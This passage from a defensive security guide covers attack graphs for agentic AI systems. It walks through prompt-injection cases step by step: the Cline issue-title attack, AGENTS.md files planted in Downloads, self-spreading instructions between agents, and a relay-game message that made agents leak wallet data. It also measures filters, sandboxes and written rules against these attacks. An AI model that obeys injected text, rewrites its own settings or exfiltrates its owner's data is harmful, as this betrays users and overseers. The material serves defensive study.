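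In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a template called a blueprint controls a set of agent identities. Researchers have shown that an attacker who takes over a blueprint could log in as the agents created from it, in some cases across several organisations. The attacker doesn't need text that persuades a model, so this is an ordinary authority edge, but one blueprint may need dozens of these edges. The blueprint deserves at least as much protection as the most powerful agent it controls.

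### The Cline case, link by link

Acts-as edges show what an agent's own identity can reach. The Cline case shows that this may not be enough, because the agent there had quite modest permissions. Khan's *Clinejection* and Cline's *Post-mortem* give the same account of how the steps of the attack connected.

| From what to what | Layers | What joined them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title of a public problem report to the agent's task | Data to goal | Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, and its instructions included the title |
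| Agent's task to commands on a build machine | Goal to infrastructure | The agent's tools could run any command |
| Build machine to stored program files | Infrastructure | The sorting job and the nightly release job shared a cache |
| Stored files to the nightly release job | Infrastructure | The release job reused cached files to save time |
| Release job to publishing tokens | Infrastructure | Tokens for test releases could also publish the real product |
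| Publishing token to a public release | Infrastructure | Cline deleted the wrong token after learning of the flaw |

The sorting job could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only valuable secret it held directly was a key for using the Claude model. But it shared a cache with the release job, because GitHub lets any job on a project's main branch use that branch's cache, even a job that doesn't need one. An intruder in the sorting job could get GitHub to discard the legitimate cached files, then store replacements for the release job to pick up that night. Somebody reviewing the agent alone might have missed this path and concluded that a successful injection would only cost Cline some money and cause a few reports to be misfiled.

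Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. But the nightly job's tokens could publish the same products directly, so an attacker who obtained one could bypass the approval.

Khan tested the opening steps in a copy of the project, where an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed the title in every attempt. Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after several more unanswered messages. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the agent and started replacing its credentials. Cline then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed token. On 17 February, eight days after the agent was removed, somebody used that token to publish the unauthorised release. Removing the agent had cut the edge from text to goal but left the rest of the path open.

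There is some evidence that an intruder used the middle of this route. Khan found odd failures in the nightly job from 31 January to 3 February, of a kind left by Khan's published cache-tampering tool. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working publishing credentials. This evidence does not establish that the intruder got in through a report's title.

The release did little damage. It added OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, and left Cline's own program unchanged. Rescana reports about 4,000 downloads, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considers the overall impact low. The intruder chose to do little damage, though, and could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

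Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. It has stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it now publishes to npm through a short-lived identity for each release instead of a stored token. Each change breaks a different link in the attack path, but other projects may still have the first link. Singh, Yang and Chen's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) tested coding agents on 696 malicious variants of problem reports from two real projects and reported a headline success rate of 79%.

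### Instruction files planted in a Downloads folder

Cline's agent started fresh for each report, so an injected instruction lasted for only one job. An injected instruction can last much longer if it gets an agent to change its own settings.

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file that the company had found in a customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knows how the file got there. It looked like routine engineering guidelines, but one section contained an instruction to install a package known to be malicious. Forever's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

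A website could have put the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that BleepingComputer journalists tried Forever's demonstration page in several browsers. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file with only a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

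Forever then tested both products. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex followed the attacker's file and ran the package it named in more than 90% of attempts. For most of these attempts, the researchers replaced the package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the file's length and dull tone helped the attack.

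For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file. Markovic explains that it contained a request for a new setting that would route the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, through the attacker's server. The server was made to look like an employer's own gateway. Claude Code added the setting about half the time.

The files were different and asked for different things, so these figures don't show that Codex is almost twice as easy to fool. The researchers did say that Claude was much harder to fool, and the attack that worked on it looked nothing like the one on Codex.

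The change to Codex persisted because it was in a settings file that applies to the whole computer. The planted text added an entry for a tool server, a small program that Codex starts whenever it opens, so every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user was working on. Deleting the file from Downloads would not remove that entry. On a map, one edge leads from the Downloads folder to the agent's goal in one session, another from that session to the settings file, and a third from the settings file to every future session.

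The attack works only if somebody starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever says about half of its customers do this, but elsewhere in the same report it says half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants at all. Forever also sells protection against such attacks, so its estimate of how many people are exposed is weaker evidence than its tests.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. This is only partly convincing, because a developer could still prevent an agent from changing its own settings without a person's approval. The planted text might still steer one session, but would not carry over to the next.

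### How instructions spread between agents

Agents also take text from one another. If the retailer's support agent hands a complicated refund to a finance agent, it usually passes on a written description of the task. That description can carry a customer's injected instruction, which then reaches the finance agent from the support agent instead of directly from the customer. The identity used for access may change at the same step. Shamir describes agents that start automated workflows in Power Automate, another Microsoft product, which start further workflows under their own connections. The final decision about access may not take into account who made the original request.

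Shared memory can also spread instructions without any direct message, since an instruction that one agent saves can reach every agent that reads the same store. MCP connections can link a public source to a private one. Schneider cites a Cisco report in which agents read public problem reports through MCP servers, followed hidden instructions in them and leaked data from private code repositories. An MCP server can also have an ordinary software flaw. One that connects agents to Atlassian's products let strangers steal the server's cloud credentials without manipulating a model. The map should therefore show each MCP server as both a source of text and an exposed service.

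*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an instruction can spread by itself. The researchers set up several copies of OpenClaw that could communicate only through simulated chat channels. An infected agent tried to get another agent to add the attacker's text to its AGENTS.md file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the file, the attacker's command ran after a restart and the newly infected agent passed the text on.

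They ran 2,250 trials across five models, three ways of delivering the text and three kinds of harmful command. The attack succeeded in 63% of the trials, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Recommending a malicious skill worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a link to a web page. In each of 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts.

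The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains spread through skills averaged 4.8 hops because each agent passed on an identical file. Chains spread through direct messages averaged 3.0 hops. Each model reworded the message slightly, so a coordinator's order could end up as a suggestion from a colleague.

A real outbreak would probably be slower, because no people were watching the test channels and there was little other conversation to distract the agents. Zhang and colleagues project that infections would settle at about 95% or more of 40,000 agents, but this assumes that every agent regularly contacts five others and that people clean up only 5% of infections in each round. The experiment is good evidence that the text can copy itself, but much weaker evidence of how far it would spread.

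Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a smaller test in a more realistic setting, an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been working for weeks. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the message to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message kept circulating for over 12 minutes and used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

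In another test on the same platform, three attacker-controlled accounts contacted an agent about a fake audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied after what looked like careful checking. Telling agents to verify unusual requests with colleagues is therefore a poor control if anyone can register as a colleague.

### Making agents harder to steer

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, add written rules to its standing instructions, or filter text before the model reads it. All three defenses make an attack along the edge from text to goal less likely to succeed, but none removes that edge.

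Training has clearly helped, but resistance to one set of attacks evidently doesn't carry over to every setting. When Microsoft Research tested models in a simulated market, smaller ones such as GPT-4o were very vulnerable to injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same attacks. But even GPT-5 struggled in the network of agents, and later in 2026 the AI Now Institute and Forever steered coding agents from leading companies.

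Zhang and colleagues tested written rules on four of their five models. Without rules, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%. The strictest version also forbade the agent to change its own files at anyone else's request, but the attack still succeeded in 37% of trials. The most common reason was that the model read the rule and the planted text in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed whichever was more specific.

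A filter that looks for known patterns can miss a reworded attack. Hermes, another open-source agent, scans skills with more than 65 rules before it installs them. The scanner blocked the original attack every time. After Zhang and colleagues reworded the attack, the scanner flagged nothing and the attack succeeded in 57% of trials. Stricter filters can catch more, but like some of the memory filters, they also block legitimate work.

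A low success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker can try again. If a model follows one injected instruction in 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits 200 differently worded reports has an 87% chance that at least one works. In practice, attempts are not fully independent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentWorm's success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three, while three independent attempts would have given 90%. Retrying still helped a good deal, so a defender should keep this edge on the map even for a well-trained model, but give it a lower probability.

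### Limiting what a steered agent can do

The other defences assume that text will sometimes steer the agent, and act on the edges that lead out from its goal.

An agent can work with the rights of the person asking instead of its maker's. The employee in Shamir's example would then see only what they could see anyway, and the acts-as edge to the maker would disappear. But this gives little protection against text from outsiders. If a finance manager asks an agent to summarise an email that contains an injected instruction, the agent acts with all of the manager's rights. The approach also rules out some useful agents. A company may want staff to get one figure from a system they aren't allowed to open, and an agent that runs overnight has no user whose rights it could use.

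Designers can also keep untrusted text away from powerful tools. Schneider recommends dividing tools between agents so that no agent both reads from an untrusted source and writes to a privileged system. To prevent data theft, Willison recommends that an agent should not have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. That rule would limit a support agent, whose job is to read strangers' messages and look up their orders.

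CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the two kinds of text within one agent. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads outside text such as emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of information with its source, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. These labels are a form of the capabilities that Hardy recommended, attached to data instead of files.

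Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a report to the address in Bob's last email. The program already limits the agent to finding an address and sending one file, so text in the email can't add a step that deletes anything. The text could still supply a false address, which a rule would have to catch, for instance by requiring the user's approval before a private file goes to an address from an email.

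On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and making payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without that protection. The loss is fairly small on average, but it falls mostly on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a colleague's list, the planning model can't plan the steps in advance. CaMeL also needs someone to write its rules, and it can't stop a false statement in an email from appearing in a summary of that email.

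This separation suits some jobs well. In a safer version of Cline's sorting agent, a model with no tools would read each report and choose a label from a fixed list, and a separate program would apply the label. A hostile title could then cause a report to be mislabeled, but it could not make the agent run a command.

Developers can also restrict where tools run. Zhang and colleagues tried two controls that OpenClaw already offers. One limits the agent to a short list of read-only commands, and the other runs its tools in a sandbox, a temporary container whose files disappear when the session ends.

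| Control | Text stays in the agent's file | Attacker's command runs | Agent passes the text on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Short list of commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The command list stopped the agent from doing the attacker's immediate damage, but the agent still infected others because it changed its instruction file through a separate file-writing tool. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would have thought the attack had failed. The sandbox stopped the infection from spreading because the change never reached the real instruction file. However, the sandbox also discards changes the agent should keep, unless someone provides an approved way to save them, and it wouldn't stop an agent steered by an attacker from misusing any account it can still reach in the same session.

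Few people seem to use either control. Among 82 readable OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub, three restricted commands and none used the sandbox. People who publish their settings may be unusually careless, but many had thought about security, since 29 of the 36 configurations that were backups of real set-ups required a login to reach the agent. A login stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but not from giving them through text the agent reads for a logged-in user.

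Human approval can stop almost any harmful action if the person notices the problem, but reviewing requests takes time. One OpenClaw operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to a version without them. Another chose to always allow one harmless command and found that a bug had allowed every command. People who see dozens of routine requests a day are also likely to stop reading them.

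Human approval is better reserved for actions that are hard to reverse or whose effects outlast the session, such as sending money, publishing software and changing the agent's own settings. The approval request should show where the important details came from, since a bank account number looks the same whether it came from the customer's record or from a stranger's email. The retailer could let its agent refund small amounts to the card that paid for the order, and have a person approve larger refunds and any sent to a different account. A steered agent could still give away small refunds, up to the refund service's daily limit.

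## Building the attack graph and searching it for paths

The retailer's security team can now describe many separate steps an attacker could take, from sending a hostile refund request to stealing a cloud credential. A team can join these steps into a small attack graph by hand, but *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner et al., 2002) calls this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. For a larger graph, it is easier to write down facts and rules and let a program build it.

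### Facts and rules

A fact is a statement about the system, such as "the support agent reads customers' tickets". A rule states what an attacker gains if certain facts are true. MulVAL, an open-source tool that researchers have extended many times, expresses both in Datalog, a simple logic language. In the same style, two rules for the retailer might look like this:

```
steers(Person, Agent) :-
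    canWrite(Person, Source),
    reads(Agent, Source),
    mayFollow(Agent, Source).

obtains(Person, Data) :-
    steers(Person, Agent),
    actsAs(Agent, Account),
    mayRead(Account, Data),
    repliesTo(Agent, Person).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the capitalised words are blanks for the program to fill in. Under the `steers` rule, a person steers an agent if the person can write to some source, the agent reads that source, and the agent might follow instructions it finds there. Under the `obtains` rule, a person who steers an agent obtains data if the agent works under an account that may read the data and the agent replies to that person. Without a reply, the person could make the agent read the data but would never see it.

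A rule applies only when all its conditions hold. Alternatives need separate rules, or different facts that fit the same rule. For example, either an outsider who can write to tickets or an intruder who can write to the refund documents can steer the support agent through what they write there.

It matters whether the team records an attack step's conditions as joint requirements or as alternatives. Suppose the retailer's servers load only signed models. To replace the model, an attacker then needs both write access to the model storage and the signing key, and may have to obtain them in different places. The attack path therefore has two branches that must both succeed. If the search program treats these conditions as alternatives, it will report an attack that cannot work. It will also miss workable attacks if it treats real alternatives as joint requirements.

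### The retailer's nine edges

Suppose an outsider wants the retailer's customer records. Like any customer, the outsider can open a ticket and upload a photo of damaged goods. A worker processes the photos, and the support agent searches a knowledge store that holds the refund documents. The team has found nine edges.

| Edge | Step | What makes it possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | Ticket text steers the agent | The agent reads every ticket and might follow text in it |
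| e2 | The steered agent reads customer records | Its account can read every customer's record, and it replies to whoever opened the ticket |
| e3 | An uploaded file runs code on the worker | The photo program has a flaw |
| e4 | Code on the worker obtains a cloud credential | The worker holds the credential where running programs can read it |
| e5 | The credential writes to the knowledge store | Its account has write permission there |
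| e6 | The knowledge store steers the agent | The agent retrieves passages from it and might follow them |
| e7 | The credential writes to the model registry | The same account can replace model versions |
| e8 | An altered model steers the agent | The server loads whatever version the registry selects |
| e9 | The credential reads a backup of the records | The same account can open the backup folder |

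The `steers` rule produces both e1 and e6, with tickets as the source in one case and the knowledge store in the other. The `obtains` rule produces e2.

A program can search forwards from what the outsider can already do. In the first round, e1 lets the outsider steer the agent and e3 lets the outsider run code on the worker. In the second, e2 gives access to the records and e4 yields the credential. In the third, the credential makes e5, e7 and e9 possible, and e9 also gives access to the records. In the fourth, e6 and e8 each provide another way to steer the agent, and in the fifth, e2 gives access to the records again.

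The outsider already controlled the agent after the first round, so a program that ignored e6 and e8 because they lead to something the attacker already has would miss two of the paths. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoid this by recording every step that can produce a result, even if an earlier step has already produced it.

Searching backwards from the records gives the same answer and makes the count easier to check. Only e2 and e9 lead directly to the records. The attacker can reach e2 through e1, e6 or e8, and e9 only through e4, so there are four paths.

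| Path | What the attacker does | Layers in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | Writes a ticket that gets the agent to send back other customers' records | Data, goal, data |
| e3, e4, e9 | Takes over the worker and copies the backup | Data, infrastructure, data |
| e3, e4, e5, e6, e2 | Takes over the worker and plants a passage for the agent to retrieve | Data, infrastructure, data, goal, data |
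| e3, e4, e7, e8, e2 | Takes over the worker and replaces the agent's model | Data, infrastructure, model, goal, data |

In the two longest paths, the attacker still has to open a ticket to receive the reply, but the ticket's text can be ordinary, so a filter on tickets would have nothing malicious to detect.

The backup path appears only because the team named the data as the target, rather than the database that usually holds it. MulVAL supports this with a type of fact that links the data's name to each place where the data is stored.

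Listing every path works for nine edges but can quickly become impossible in larger graphs. If an attack has ten stages and the attacker can choose among three steps at each, the graph has 30 edges but 59,049 paths. It is usually better to keep the graph and search it to answer specific questions, such as whether an outsider can reach the records without using the worker. Finding the attack with the fewest steps can also be very slow when steps have several conditions. Ammann and colleagues instead find an attack that would fail if any step were removed, which is much quicker and often good enough.

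### Origins of the method

The retailer's graph keeps each gain as a separate fact, which early attack graphs did not do. Phillips and Swiler (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed building a graph from templates of known attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. A path through their graph could be a new attack made up of known steps. But each node described the attacker's whole situation at one moment, including which machines the attacker had reached, with what rights, and what had changed along the way.

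The number of such situations grows fast. If an attacker can take ten steps that don't affect one another, there are 1,024 combinations of completed steps. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work with a model checker, a program that examines the states a system can pass through. Ammann and colleagues cite a test of that approach on five machines with eight kinds of attack. The test took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

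Ammann and colleagues pointed out that the same problem needs at most 229 nodes if each node is a single fact, such as "the attacker has a login on this machine". This relies on their assumption that attackers never lose anything they have gained and that no step prevents another. The graph then needs to record only ten results for ten independent steps, whatever order they happen in.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) combined this assumption with Datalog and automatic scans for known flaws. On an ordinary PC of the time, the program analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. After an analysis, it checks what each person could reach against a policy that lists what they are allowed to reach, and reports the differences.

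Under one of MulVAL's original rules, an attacker who can change a user's files may gain that user's rights, because the user might later run an altered program. In the retailer's system, e5 and e6 work the same way, except that an agent reads a document instead of a person running a program.

### When attackers lose what they gained

The assumption that attackers keep every gain isn't strictly true. Ammann and colleagues describe an attack that uses up a network port, so the attacker can't use that port for a similar attack elsewhere. They argue that it's still reasonable to treat both attacks as possible, because a clever attacker could switch the port back and forth. Their laboratory had spent more than a year describing attacks for a model checker and had found none for which the assumption was less plausible. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues instead that models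 relying on the assumption can't represent real situations.

Attackers on agentic systems fairly often lose access they have gained, because tokens expire, sessions end or defenders notice them. Ammann and colleagues say explicitly that they don't model an attacker getting caught. Leaving such losses out of the graph mostly errs on the side of caution for a defender, since the graph may include attacks that would fail in practice but won't omit one because a token might expire.

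The exceptions are steps that need two short-lived gains at the same time. If each token lasts ten minutes and the attacker can obtain only one an hour, the graph will show a path that the attacker can't complete. The team can write the lifetime of each gain beside its edge and check the most important paths by hand. Expiry gives less protection on the path through the model registry, because an altered model stays there after the credential expires.

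### From networks to models and agents

MulVAL originally treated a training file like any other file, so a path that reached one stopped there. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) added facts that link a model to its training data, to the program that trains it and to the service that answers queries. One of its rules for poisoning has ten conditions, including that the attacker can write to both the training examples and their labels, and that the company keeps retraining the model on them.

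The test system retrains its model every hour on data from an internal store. The attacker wants the model to make a wrong prediction. On one path, the attacker queries the public prediction service until an input produces a wrong prediction. On the other, the attacker breaks into the web server, uses a second flaw to change the data in the store, and waits for the next training run. An ordinary network graph would show the break-in and the changed data, but not the effect on the model.

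Bitton and colleagues multiplied likelihood by impact to score the query path at 0.2 and the poisoning path at 0.1. This ranking depends on the likelihood of 0.35 they used for the poisoning step. The formula printed in their paper would give 0.71, which would put both paths at about 0.2, but the formula may be a misprint.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to multi-agent applications. Its facts record which agent takes the user's request, which agents pass work to each other, and which ones reach the internet or a mail server. In one of its two cases, a hostile instruction in a request to a trip planner sends the research agent to an attacker's website, and the agent that writes the itinerary then directs the traveller to a dangerous address. In the other, an attacker's emails make an automatic responder send back the subjects and opening words of confidential messages.

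The tool found both attacks, but the researchers had written rules for these two scenarios and supplied the weaknesses as facts. The result shows that the language can describe attacks on agents. It is much weaker evidence that the tool would find an attack its users hadn't thought of.

Some rules also include conditions that an attack probably doesn't need. The rule for leaking emails requires that the attacker can first get the responder to reveal its internal instructions, because that is what the researchers did. An attacker who guessed how the responder worked could presumably skip that step. If a company stopped the instructions from leaking, the email path would disappear from its graph, although the emails might still be at risk. It's safer to leave out conditions that only make an attack easier.

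### Identity graphs

A separate line of work studies the many attack paths through company networks that need no software flaw. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) addresses identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker takes over one computer, uses the privileges of the people logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process with whoever is logged in on those. BloodHound applies the same idea to the directories where companies keep their accounts and permissions.

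Each edge in such a graph is enough by itself, so the program can use ordinary shortest-path algorithms. The software checks any joint conditions before it draws an edge. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes how BloodHound's new extension for AWS does this. Several kinds of policy can grant or block the same action, so the extension evaluates them together and draws only the relationships that result. It covers more than 20 types of cloud resource and over 150 kinds of relationship.

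In Kohler's example, developers can reach production through a chain of permissions, although no single policy gives them access. An identity used for building software in a development account can't administer the production system, but it can change a small program that runs under a more powerful role. That role can assume a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production.

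The extension for Microsoft's agents, also announced in July 2026, adds agents, their makers, automated workflows and the connections between them. It includes acts-as edges, through which a person who can instruct an agent can use the agent's identity. Shamir says an attack graph is useful only when its edges have "defensible semantics", meaning that someone can state exactly what an edge means and show evidence for it. BloodHound therefore draws an acts-as edge only after confirming that the agent doesn't work with the rights of the person asking. It leaves out several other relationships that probably matter, including who can use a shared connection, because it can't yet collect them reliably.

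This rule prevents many false alarms, but a missing edge in BloodHound may mean only that nobody could check it. Defenders can keep suspected edges in the graph under a separate label, so that unchecked edges aren't mistaken for ones that don't exist. They can then search with and without the suspected edges to distinguish the paths they can prove from those they may be missing. If a suspected edge would open a new path to customer records, the team should check whether it is real.

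Shamir's list of relationships also omits the documents an agent reads. For a system like the retailer's, an identity graph could supply the permissions behind e5, e7 and e9, and the acts-as part of e2. The team would still have to add e1, e6 and e8, where control passes through text or a model. A vulnerability scanner might find the flaw behind e3.

### Automatic construction

Writing facts and rules by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate both. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, September 2026) describes a system that turns the reports of three common scanners into facts for MulVAL. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, wrote the rules in advance from descriptions of known attack techniques, and Stevanovic and Wachter inspected the rules that concerned websites. MulVAL then applied the rules to the facts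 without a language model, so an analyst can trace each step back to a rule and a fact.

They tested the system on 54 web security exercises where a player has to exploit a small website to find a hidden text. The researchers knew from the published solutions and source code which kinds of flaw each exercise required. The system took a median of 25 seconds, of which MulVAL's reasoning took less than three.

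It produced a graph with a path to the target for each of the 54 exercises. But in 24 of them (44%), no path contained any of the flaws the solution required. The graphs covered every required flaw in 28 exercises and only some in the other two. On average, 84% of the paths in a graph contained none of the required flaws.

The 84% may overstate the problem, because a path through a real flaw that the exercise's designers hadn't intended would also count as irrelevant. The 24 failures are harder to excuse, because they show that a graph can contain a convincing path to its target and still miss the entry point that matters. The study also provides little evidence about long paths, since only four exercises required more than one kind of flaw, and the system found all the required flaws in just one of them.

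For now, automation is probably most useful for collecting facts, because they change often and computers can check them. Rules change less often, but a wrong rule affects every path that uses it. A language model can draft the rules, but a person should read each one before relying on it.

### What makes agents hard to model

In a logical attack graph, a step is either possible or impossible, but an agent follows hostile text only some of the time. Gandhi and colleagues collected published success rates in a database, which began with 44 entries covering 37 versions of language models. These rates are a useful start, but they depend on the exact wording of the attack and go out of date when a supplier updates the model. When building the graph, the team should include an edge for any step that could plausibly work, then account for its success rate when ranking the paths.

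Filters need the same treatment. Under Gandhi and colleagues' rules, an agent is open to prompt injection only if its input has no filter. Installing any filter therefore removes the prompt injection edge from the graph, even though attackers can often get past one.

Agents also gain tools while they run. If the retailer's agent connects to an outside tool server, the supplier can add a tool overnight that the team never reviewed. The attack graph would then be out of date. Gandhi and colleagues' model has this limitation because it describes a fixed set of agents and connections. One solution is to draw two versions of the edges that leave the agent, a narrower one for what its present tools can do and a wider one for everything its accounts permit. If only the wider version contains a path to the records, a single new tool might be enough to open it. The graph should also include an edge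 to the agent from whoever can add that tool.

The reasoning needed to rebuild the graph after each change takes seconds, but collecting the facts takes longer. In Ou and colleagues' tests, scanning one machine took almost four minutes, far longer than analysing 2,000 machines. A practical system would collect new facts whenever somebody changes a permission, a tool or an agent's instructions, and then rerun the search.

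Undiscovered flaws are the most serious gap. A scanner can't report them, so no rule can use them and the graph has no edge for them. On 8 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environment were using a path to the internet through the rebuilt package mirror, but a graph built from known flaws would not have shown it.

### Assuming that a component is already compromised

A team can allow for unknown flaws by assuming that an attacker already controls an exposed component, running the search again, and repeating this for each exposed component. Ou and colleagues built this into MulVAL in 2005. Their program adds an imaginary flaw to each kind of software in turn and checks whether an attacker could then violate the policy. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds. Trying every pair of flaws took four and a half minutes.

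Suppose the retailer fixes the photo program's flaw, which removes e3. Three of the four paths disappear from the graph, and the photo worker looks harmless. If the team assumes that an attacker controls the worker anyway, all three come back, because the credential and its permissions haven't changed.

| Component assumed compromised | How an outsider might reach it | Remaining steps to the records |
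| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo worker | An unknown flaw in the photo program | e4, e9; or e4, e5, e6, e2; or e4, e7, e8, e2 |
| Knowledge store | A supplier's stolen login | e6, e2 |
| Model registry | A model that somebody altered before delivery | e8, e2 |
| Support agent | Hostile text from a source the team overlooked | e2 |

The table shows that an outsider who got into the knowledge store or the model registry without going through the worker, which had looked like the only route, would be two steps from the records.

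This kind of search can also change decisions about which flaws to leave alone. On a real network, MulVAL found four known flaws in a group of workstations. Three required an attacker to already have access to the machine, and only trusted people had it. The administrators fixed the fourth, which an outsider could exploit, and the researchers argued that the others could wait because fixing them meant restarting machines in use. That was reasonable for the known flaws, but a new flaw open to outsiders would give an attacker the access that the other three required. A search with one imaginary flaw would have revealed this.

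The team can search for paths by assuming that one exposed component is compromised at a time, and then trying pairs of the most exposed components. If it assumed that every component was compromised at once, every target would be reachable and the result would be useless.

### Signs of a bad graph

An attack graph that looks thorough can still predict attacks badly. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) used MulVAL and a commercial vulnerability scanner to analyse 199 machines in eight invented organisations. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the machines for two days. They were more than three times as likely to compromise a machine that MulVAL had marked unreachable as one it had marked reachable.

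A machine that survived doesn't prove that a predicted path was wrong, since the teams had limited time. It is clearer that the predictions missed some paths, because the attackers took over 29% of the machines that were supposed to be out of reach. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's inaccuracy and the way MulVAL interpreted information about flaws, rather than MulVAL's logic. An earlier study had found that scanners detect only about half the flaws in a network. The machines ran outdated software with many published flaws, which scanners are designed to find. A graph of an agentic system built only from scanner results would probably do worse, because scanners don't look for text that steers an agent.

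Reviewers can look for several warning signs without attacking anything.

| Sign | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- |
| Every path starts with a known software flaw | The team imported a scanner's report and left out permissions and text |
| No edge leads from a document, ticket or memory entry to an agent | The graph covers only identities and machines |
| An edge says only that two components are "connected" | Nobody has worked out what the attacker needs or gains |
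| Almost every component leads to every target | The rules have too few conditions, or treat joint conditions as alternatives |
| Installing a filter removes an edge completely | The graph treats a partial defence as a perfect one |
| The graph omits an attack that somebody has already carried out on the system | A fact or rule is missing, and other paths may depend on it |
| Nothing has changed since the agent received new tools | The facts are out of date |

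A reviewer can also pick a few edges at random and ask the team for the evidence behind each one. For e5, the team should be able to point to the permission that lets the worker's credential change the knowledge store, and say when somebody last checked it. The reviewer should ask about missing edges too. If the team says an agent can't reach a system, it should be able to name the setting that prevents this, since an edge may also be missing because nobody checked for it.

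## Ranking the paths and choosing where to cut them

Once the retailer's team trusts its attack graph, it has to decide what to fix first. The graph has nine edges and four paths from an outsider to the customer records. Removing any edge will require work or take away something that staff use.

### Why severity scores don't rank paths

Most security teams already have a ranking of individual flaws, because their scanners attach a severity score to each known flaw. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and mainly reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do. A company can adjust a score for its own systems, but the adjusted score still describes only one flaw.

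Of the retailer's nine edges, only e3, the flaw in the photo program, would normally get a score. The others depend on permissions, on where somebody stored a credential, or on how a model responds to text. Suppose e3 scores 9.8, which is critical, and the team fixes it in a day. The team then has nothing left on its list, but an outsider can still get customer records by writing a ticket.

A flaw's score also leaves out what an attacker can reach from the flawed program. The two Marimo intrusions, for example, started from the same flaw but ended in different places. Adding up the scores along a path doesn't help, because each extra step raises the total even though it makes the attack harder.

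Kohler makes a similar complaint about tools that check cloud settings. These tools test whether a policy is too permissive, but an attacker wants to know whether the identity they have just taken over can reach an administrator's role. Kohler's company sells software that looks for a "choke point", a relationship that many paths share, so that removing it closes them all. Cutting at a choke point is good advice when one exists. In the retailer's graph, e2, e3 and e4 each lie on three of the four paths, so removing any one of them leaves the fourth open.

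### How likely an outsider is to reach the records

To compare fixes, the team can estimate how likely each attack step is to succeed. The example below uses invented figures and, for now, treats each step as succeeding or failing independently of the others.

| Path | Probability of each step | Chance that the whole path works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket (e1, e2) | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Backup (e3, e4, e9) | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 5.4% |
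| Planted passage (e3, e4, e5, e6, e2) | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Replaced model (e3, e4, e7, e8, e2) | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.9% |

The four probabilities add up to 18.1%, but this overstates the risk because it counts an attack more than once when several paths succeed at the same time. The easiest way to get the correct figure is to split the problem by whether the outsider obtains the worker's credential, which requires both e3 and e4 and so happens 9% of the time.

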